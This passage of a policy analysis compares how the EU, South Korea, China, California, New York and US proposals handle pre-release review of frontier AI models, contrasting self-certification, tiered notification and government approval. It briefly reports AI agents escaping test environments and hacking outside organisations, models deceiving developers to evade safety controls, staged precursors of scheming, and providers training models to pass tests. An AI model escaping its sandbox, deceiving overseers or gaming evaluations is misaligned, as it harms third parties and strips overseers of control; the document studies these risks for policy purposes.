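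After the second cut, the database entry will still name the condition that the developer relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", but journalists and competitors won't see the argument for it. Only an authority can get that, by asking for the full assessment, and it first needs a reason to pick that system out of the database. Authorities may also use the database for their own checks, which the thinner entries will make harder.

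None of this has been tried. The Omnibus moved the start date for the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk and harmless systems by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Developers have time to read the final version before they have to sign anything.

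### South Korea: decide, or ask the ministry

South Korea comes closest to giving developers a choice between certifying and consulting. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a company that offers an AI product or service to review in advance whether that product or service is "high-impact". If the company isn't sure, it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The ministry can take advice from an expert committee. The act's enforcement decree gives the ministry 30 days to answer, extendable once by another 30.

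High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the act lists. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company whose product qualifies must manage the product's risks, be able to explain its results, arrange human oversight and keep records.

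A company that sells a tool for summarising loan applications may be unsure whether the tool makes a judgement that significantly affects applicants when a bank officer reads the summary and then decides. The company can answer that question itself and record its reasons, or send the product's details to the ministry for an official answer. Under the EU's Article 6, it could only decide for itself, and the authorities might disagree.

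Under the Korean act, companies don't have to ask the ministry whether a product is high-impact, and those that ask don't have to wait for the answer before release. A company that suspects its product is high-impact has little reason to ask, whereas one that is confident of a favourable answer gets useful legal cover. Companies therefore have the most reason to withhold the doubtful cases, which a regulator most needs to see. Tiered notification tries to solve this by making consultation compulsory in a borderline zone, but that requires a test precise enough to show where the zone begins, and "significant effect on basic rights" is too vague.

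The act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act is less than a year old, so a developer that decided a close case in its own favour has so far risked almost no penalty.

The high-impact categories also leave out most of the dangers that frontier developers test for, because the categories are based on where a product is used. A general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking does not clearly fit any of them. The act has separate safety duties for the largest models, starting at a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. South Korea's consultation procedure is in a different part of the act from these duties.

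### China: filing that works like approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The measures don't cover a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public.

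The Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. That is roughly how it works for ordinary recommendation algorithms, whose providers file within ten working days of starting the service. A generative AI provider must instead submit its materials before launch to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and may test the service before the case goes to the national level. The service can launch once it has its filing number. This procedure is a form of approval, because the service cannot launch if officials do nothing.

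Chinese officials look for quite different things from the capability thresholds in American companies' frameworks. A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 listed 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial and personal rights. It called for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers were acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a second bank, made up of questions it should not answer. Providers assess themselves to some extent, since they run these tests and file the results, but officials can check the results before anyone uses the product.

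Of the regulators in the table, only China's have the advantage of a definite pass mark. They can set one because counting unacceptable answers is much easier than measuring how far a model would help someone build a weapon. But a pass mark also gives providers a reason to train for the test. And a model could pass every question while being very capable at cyberattacks, since the tests cover what it says when asked, not everything it can do.

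Products built on someone else's model can take a lighter route. If an app calls a model that has already been through filing, the app's provider registers it with the local office of the CAC and doesn't repeat the full procedure. A bank that adds an existing chatbot to its website, for example, would normally use this route. By the end of 2024, according to the CAC's announcements, 302 generative AI services had completed filing and 105 apps or functions had completed registration. These figures show that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch. They are weaker evidence about whether the same would work for dangerous capabilities, where each review needs scarcer expertise.

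There are signs that some in China are interested in a system more like tiered notification. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a World Internet Conference project with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. These are the writers' views, not official policy. The report also assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found most weaker at testing and verification than at setting up institutions.

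### California and New York: publish at release

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to tell the public, and to some extent the state, what they have done. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

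Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and must publish a safety framework and review it every year. In effect, they set and publish their own thresholds, then report how the model compares.

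No official has to read any of this before release. The state can object only afterwards, when the attorney general can sue a large developer that didn't publish, made a materially false statement or broke its own framework. It would be hard to win such a case over a borderline rating, because frameworks leave so much to the developer's judgement. (A dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex turned on a question of this kind.)

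Unusually, SB 53 also covers the use of models before release, which release-based rules miss. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. If Larkspur's engineers used Heron for six months before release, California would have received information about that use, but only a summary of Larkspur's own conclusions.

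Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt. A model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, might not count if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly incident summary, which should give the first official picture of how developers interpret the definition.

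New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main differences as a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a requirement that large developers keep the state informed about their ownership and business. This information is filed with a regulator and identifies the company, but it does not cover how dangerous its models are. New York officials can also make further rules, so the state could require more later without a new law.

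California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation and dropped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the requirement was added to California's bill in July 2025 but left out of the final text, and that New York's legislators removed theirs after fierce opposition. California's developers now have to disclose only whether they used an outside evaluator. More broadly, the paper finds that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. This helps explain why neither state's law has a waiting period, since companies had published their own frameworks but had not volunteered to wait for anyone's permission.

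Congress may override both laws. A bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect laws like these two. The draft would replace them with similar federal duties, including a transparency report by the time a model is released, and add regular audits by licensed private bodies.

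### The EU's first enforcement test

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. At the same time, it opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel could matter a good deal for classification, because a developer's own staff are the most likely to know if it tested a model half-heartedly.

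OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to attract attention, because of security incidents rather than a missing notice or a disputed classification. Over the summer, AI agents at both labs had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations: Hugging Face in OpenAI's case, and three others in Anthropic's. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the Act's first enforcement test.

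Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission was more cautious, saying that it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. Officials reportedly wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any victims were based in the EU. For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales is a far more serious threat than California's $1 million.

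It's unclear whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act over incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. There is some support for that approach in the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's life begins at the start of its main training run and developers of systemic-risk models should assess and reduce risks from then on. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could well decide that the Act's exemption takes precedence.

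Early notice will be less useful if the lawyers are right, because the Commission could learn of a powerful model months before release but have no power over how the developer tests it in the meantime.

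## The case for letting developers certify or consult

None of the main reformers has proposed tiered notification in full. The case for it comes from groups that each want part of it, including OpenAI, safety researchers and some California legislators.

### Putting reviewers where the danger is

The central argument is that oversight should match the level of risk. Belfield (2024) argues for this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so that oversight doesn't needlessly slow low-risk training runs. Belfield would exempt developers below a compute threshold. Those above it could easily afford the cost of oversight, which would be a small fraction of their development spending. Tiered notification applies the same reasoning to a model's capability instead of its training compute.

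Letting developers certify clearly safe models could reduce the number of review teams the government needs. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each finish 12 models a year and a full review occupies one team for 90 days. Reviewing all 60 models would take about 15 teams working all year. If developers certify the 50 that are clearly safe, three teams can review the other ten.

Supporters can plausibly add that most releases are minor updates. But a dangerous model would usually still be dangerous after a minor update, so Heron 1.1, the invented update from the first section, would return to the 90-day queue unless the rule also accounted for how much a model had changed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for "clear thresholds" for when later versions need a new evaluation, but doesn't suggest any.

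Developers also know their models best, because they have the training records and start working with the models much earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An official who gets a model for 30 days starts out knowing much less about it. But OpenAI itself says the government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no private company can replicate. Larkspur, Heron's developer, knows what Heron can tell someone about a pathogen, but the government may know better which steps would-be attackers find hard. The two therefore have good reason to discuss a borderline biology result.

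Much of the appeal for companies is certainty. With published thresholds, Larkspur could test a clearly safe model and know at once that it didn't have to wait. A review deadline would limit the delay in doubtful cases. OpenAI had no fixed end date when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In return, officials would learn about a worrying ability while it was still emerging, rather than on the day of release.

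### California's abandoned safe tier

The nearest thing to a self-certified safe tier was in SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that covered models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed an early version, which let a developer make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, even after other people had modified it. The hazardous capabilities were:

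- enabling someone to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- doing as much damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person;
- enabling other threats of similar severity.

A developer that made the determination before training had to certify it under penalty of perjury and give its reasons. A developer could instead test the finished model and then certify, sending the certificate to the state up to 30 days after launch. The bill excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But the developer was still liable if it had ignored a risk that others, such as the maker of a comparable model, had already identified. That seems a sensible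 way to separate bad luck from carelessness, and it gives developers a reason to read each other's safety reports.

The bill had no consultation tier. A developer that couldn't certify its model had to add safeguards and then judge for itself whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

Industry groups complained that a developer had to rule out dangerous abilities before training but could test for them only by training. The committee replied that the developer only had to determine whether it could rule them out, and if it couldn't, it could still train the model under extra safeguards. By June, the safe tier had become the "limited duty exemption", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) abolished it. The committee thought it confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist. It also saw little sense in exempting some models from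 a bill that treated all models above the compute threshold as inherently risky.

The first objection doesn't apply to tiered notification, which classifies finished models. The second raises the harder question of whether legislators should trust a developer's test results enough to let those results override a compute threshold. Without the exemption, developers well behind the frontier would have had to do the same paperwork as the leaders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill that September, so California never tried either version.

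The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced another proposal, model federal legislation for advanced AI that had more tiers but gave the government more control. According to the blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, the legislation put no restrictions on "low-concern" systems, required monthly checks for capability gains on medium-concern ones, and required permits for the two levels above. The monthly checks could catch gains made after a model's first classification, which a single certificate would not cover.

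### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same day as Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers ask whether a model is covered but doesn't require them to. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess the model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend further protections, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

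In the first section's terms, this is notification with a pause. The developer certifies nothing, because CAISI tests every model in scope. But the developer may still end up classifying its own models. The blueprint doesn't specify who decides whether a model is among "the most capable", or whether an update has crossed the threshold for a new evaluation, and officials can't easily make either judgement about a model they haven't seen.

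OpenAI also writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", yet it leaves each release decision to the lab. The two positions are compatible if Congress uses CAISI's findings to change the rules. But Congress would take much longer to pass a law than a company takes to release a model.

Khan (2026) gives the most detailed critique in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint of the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan argues that "mandatory" becomes "closer to 'advisory'", and that CAISI would in practice be a well-funded team of government testers attached to a disclosure rule. Khan criticizes the deadline most strongly, because the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks the main difficulty would be hiring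 experts whom companies can pay more, rather than buying computing power.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline, instead of automatic release. This would help with an ordinary backlog, but the law would still need a default for when the extension ran out.

Khan does credit the blueprint with not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. The risk of such a censor looks less theoretical after what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 later in June.

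### Reporting the early signs

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, propose that warnings begin long before a model reaches a threshold. They would break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. In their analogy, a thief who wants to burgle a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

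Each precursor's zone depends on how close it is to the final capability. For scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the ones people intended, a model enters the first zone when it can reason about itself. Further along, it can reason about who oversees it and why it might hide its goals, and then it can lie about its abilities. Close to the red line, it can lie about them under strong oversight.

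A developer would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute when internal tests first found it. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model neared the red line and could warn its counterparts abroad. The scheme is voluntary and would add detail to a promise companies made in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments to share information with trusted bodies. Disclosure at the time could come well after a model's release. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but published its system card, a report on the model's risks and testing, on 8 August.

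Reports like these would make a 30-day review more realistic. Officials who had followed Heron's progress in biology would already understand the tests when they received its borderline score of 46.

The scheme assumes, though, that researchers can identify the precursors and that developers test often enough to see them appear. A model could pass through several zones between two tests. Today's best models clearly already have some of the abilities in the early zones, such as achieving goals, so reports of those abilities would no longer give much warning.

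Pistillo and Stix prefer safety institutes partly because most of them are not regulators, and companies share less when the information could be used against them. This is a problem for a consultation tier, in which developers would share their doubts with the body that may block or fine them. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall between the officials who receive the information and those who enforce the rules, or legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith. It might be hard to persuade developers to trust a firewall in the United States, where CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also handled the export controls on Anthropic.

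### Notice before training

Other proposals would have developers notify the government before a model exists. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, partly because harmful abilities could appear unexpectedly and models could spread quickly. They expected voluntary certification to help but thought it would probably not be enough unless the government could also punish violations or license models.

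President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 put some of this into practice that October. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), companies had to notify the government of plans to train frontier models, outline how they would reduce the risks, and disclose what their testers found. The Commerce Department later proposed quarterly reports. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

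Belfield would begin with a similar notice and add requirements as the risks grew, so notice could be a first step towards approval rather than an alternative to it. The developer would later have to submit a structured argument that the training run was acceptably safe, and eventually might need permission to start. Regulators might also come to authorise the release of high-risk models. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced AI chips.

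Like the EU's two-week notice, a notice before training would give officials time to find reviewers. But officials would learn little from it about the model's abilities, so it could not replace consultation about test results.

More recent proposals cover the time between training and release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants confidential quarterly disclosures about the automation of AI research, and a further disclosure within four business days of any material change. Under a rule like that, the government would know about a sudden jump in a model's research ability even if the developer did not plan to release the model.

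The four most developed proposals leave quite different things to the developer:

| | What the developer certifies | What it tells the government, and when | Can officials stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | That the model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one | The certificate and its basis, before training or up to 30 days after launch | Only through the courts, in response to harm or an imminent threat |
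| OpenAI | Nothing | It submits the model for evaluation before release | No |
| Pistillo and Stix | Nothing | Each precursor, when tests first find it | No |
| Belfield | Nothing at first; later, it argues that the training run is safe | Its plans, before a large training run | Not at first, but possibly later |

### What the case depends on

A tiered system needs tests that can put a model in the right tier. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed methods even for cyber and biological weapons, let alone for loss of control or AI that improves itself. Fairly crude tests can be enough for the safe tier if its margin is wide. For example, Larkspur doesn't need an exact score to show that Heron is far from automating AI research. The borderline tier needs much more accurate tests, because a small error there can change whether the developer has to consult anyone.

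Developers also have to report honestly, including about how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities. The threat of perjury deters lying but does little about an executive who sincerely believes the results of weak tests. The regulator also has to answer in time, or the default outcome applies.

### Is a notice only information?

Critics can object that if officials have no power to act on a notice, it gives them only information. Supporters can partly answer that officials can use the information under other laws, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Published findings can also put off customers, and a developer that ignored a warning might find it harder to defend itself in court. OpenAI's proposal would add some pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. But that would mainly penalise developers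 that skipped the evaluation, since a model that did badly would still have been evaluated.

Khan accepts that disclosure and later liability can work for most of the blueprint, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. This is a strong objection to OpenAI's plan, which has no veto at any level of danger. It is weaker against tiered notification if developers cannot release top-tier models until officials approve them. The objection still applies to the borderline tier if developers may release a model when the regulator doesn't reply, particularly an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. A regulator might reasonably let Larkspur sell access to Heron after 30 days without a reply, but require explicit approval before Larkspur published the weights.

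## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval want officials to make the final decision on every frontier release. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress proposed two bills that would come close to requiring this. Requiring approval only for open weights would be a compromise.

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would have faced fines of at least $1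 million a day. Developers would have had to take part in the tests but not pass them, so even this bill stopped short of requiring government approval.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Governments deal with most bad products after they go on sale, through recalls, fines and lawsuits. That works if the harm stops when the product is withdrawn and the company can afford to pay for the damage. A pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model would continue after the model was withdrawn, and the developer could not afford to pay for the damage.

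The history of US drug law is probably the best argument for blocking a product by default. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after its maker applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She doubted the safety data but had no proof of harm, so she kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

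A busier or less stubborn reviewer than Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration might have approved thalidomide. Her delay gave time for evidence of birth defects to arrive from countries where the drug was already on sale. If a developer held back an AI model everywhere during a review, officials would have only their tests to rely on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs society $500 million in delayed benefits, catches half of all dangerous models, and prevents $1 trillion of damage whenever it catches one. The review is then worth doing if more than one model in 1,000 would otherwise cause that damage. The risk might well be higher than that for a model near a threshold, but it should be much lower for one far below every threshold, so the same calculation favours letting clearly safe models skip the review.

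### Developers judging their own products

The second argument is about conflicts of interest. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They cited incidents with AI agents that summer and accounts from several whistleblowers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, compared the situation to that of social media companies, which Congress left to regulate themselves.

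This can happen even when everyone is honest. If an ambiguous result can be read two ways, and one reading would delay a launch by three months, a manager will find it easy to believe the other. OpenAI had to make several judgements like this about Astra.

Mandatory outside testing, which OpenAI's own blueprint proposes, would deal with part of the conflict without any approval power. Approval power matters when the tests leave the evaluators worried and the developer still wants to release the model. Companies could still run their own tests under an approval system, just as drug makers run their own clinical trials and the FDA reviews the plans and the data.

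### Firms that can walk away

Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, that because submitting models to CAISI is voluntary, developers "can walk away at any time". Sexton thinks the country would never tolerate this for other potentially dangerous products. The leading labs have cooperated so far, but they have done so while competing for the government's goodwill, and a company that expected a bad result would have the most reason to leave.

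The memo also argues that the government already has a veto and uses it badly. Sexton writes that the Fable 5 directive came after Amazon alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and that the government treated GPT-5.5 very differently, though its capabilities were similar. On this view, a mandatory process would restrain officials as well as companies, because officials would have to judge every model by the same evidence.

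Sexton's proposal would cover any lab releasing a frontier model in the United States, with "frontier" defined by training volume and capability. Each model would need an independent judgment of whether it is safe to release. Decisions to block a release would be time-limited and reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get models first. Sexton calls this early access "tiered", meaning that the release is staged. The memo includes no tier in which developers certify their own models.

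CAISI could make the decision, or the government could license private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Sexton doesn't choose between them. CAISI could use classified information more easily, while IVOs might be better protected from White House pressure, though the labs would be paying them.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June 2026, two days before the directive against its own models. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. They would show how they had reduced the risks, publish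 the results and, in Anthropic's words, "answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results".

Anthropic took aviation as its model. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground it later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. This power is closer to grounding a plane than to certifying its design, so in the first section's terms it is notification with a strong veto.

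Models in the framework's lower tier fall outside the rules altogether. If Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, had $300 million in revenue and spent $800 million on research, the framework would not cover its model Heron, however good Heron was at hacking. It would cover a huge but harmless model from a big company.

Anthropic's June framework would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a much narrower test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more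 than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework.

The word "imminent" matters most. A review before release should catch a model that makes a biological attack somewhat more likely over the next few years, but that danger is hard to describe as imminent.

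Even if the danger were imminent, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from failing to block a model. The objection is weakened by the requirement that the judge find a grave risk before making any order, but the omission still weights the decision against blocking. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws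 and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft

The two December bills are tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Under both, a regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. Neither would override stronger state laws, unlike a Senate draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that September.

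Of the proposals, Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to pure government approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and could not release it if officials never responded. IVOs would carry out the evaluations, so the bill combines government approval with private auditing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That slightly overstates the similarity, because a developer today can legally release a model even if officials never respond.

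The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

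The evaluators' location matters because officials would test Heron before Larkspur's own engineers started using it. The drawback is that these officials could come to see things as Larkspur does. Critics have the same worry about the examiners whom American supervisors keep inside the largest banks.

| | Which models | Who evaluates them | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | An Energy Department programme | Fine developers that deploy without taking part |
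| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 operations, from developers with large AI revenue or spending | The developer and independent evaluators | Block or reverse a deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | IVOs | Refuse permission to release |
| SAFE AI draft | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Government staff inside the company | Set standards and block a release |

Hashim and colleagues describe no self-certified tier in either December bill. A less advanced model is exempt from review because it falls outside the definition, not because its developer has tested it and found it safe. Cheating on tests is therefore less useful for avoiding review, but reviewers could spend as long on a harmless frontier model as on a dangerous one.

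The SAFE AI draft also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, routine testing might begin at the end of 2028.

### Would approval take too long?

Frontier developers release models every few months, but agencies like the FDA can take years to approve a product, as Sexton concedes. Sexton's memo cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. OpenAI began launching GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, so a 90-day review would have taken longer than the gap between them.

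Developers could still release as many models if officials can review several at once. Each model would arrive three months late, so customers would always use something three months older than they otherwise would. This is a modest drawback for most uses. It is more serious for people who need the new model for defence, such as security teams trying to find flaws before attackers do, which is a good reason for Sexton's proposal to give them access first. It could also be serious if foreign developers faced no delay. All of this assumes enough reviewers; with too few, the wait would grow with every new model.

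During a long wait for approval, the developer can keep using the model internally, possibly to build its successor. An approval rule that covered only public release would therefore widen the gap between the models that companies have and those that the public knows about. The SAFE AI draft deals with this better than such a rule would.

### Could a president abuse the power?

Sexton accepts that future administrations could use executive control over releases to interfere for reasons other than safety. Requiring approval makes one kind of abuse especially easy, because an official can punish a company by doing nothing. If the government only had the power to block releases, the official would at least have to issue an order, which a court could examine.

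Congress could reduce the danger by setting a firm deadline and adopting De Mooy's proposals for written reasons and appeals. US courts can already order agencies that delay unreasonably to act, but such cases can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Sexton also suggests that IVOs could insulate decisions from politics, though only partly, because the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model under the House FRONTIER Act.

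Anthropic's draft bill gave the decision to judges, understandably after the Fable 5 episode. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. But most protections against a vindictive official also protect a reckless developer. A sensible compromise might be to let officials block a model immediately for a short period, then require them to persuade a judge.

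### Prior restraint

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it. It is uncertain whether blocking the release of an AI model would count as prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the export licensing rules for it were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never gave a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but noted that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

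Model weights seem to have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, because programmers read code to learn from it, whereas nobody reads billions of weights. A government that blocked a model because it could break into power stations would be regulating what the model does, but blocking it for the political opinions in its output would be censoring speech. China's review of chatbots would surely fail in an American court for that reason.

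If judges treated approval as a licence to speak, the case could depend on what happens when officials don't decide in time. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to issue a licence or go to court within a brief, fixed period. A law that blocked a model indefinitely while officials said nothing would break that rule. A law that allowed release at the deadline, unless the government had gone to court, would probably satisfy it. Anthropic's draft is safer on this point than a licensing law like the MONITOR Act. The government might still successfully defend a stricter system, but its supporters should expect a long lawsuit.

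### Does drug-style approval fit AI?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires certain experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on their results. They find that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a particular substance with a stated use, while people can retrain a model, connect it to new tools and use it for almost anything.
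- Nobody knows the odds of the worst harms, or even what all of them are. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A clinical trial can count side effects, but a developer cannot run a trial that counts catastrophes.
- The risks can spread beyond the people who chose to use the product.
- Several actors share the responsibility, including the developer, the companies that build on its model and the users.

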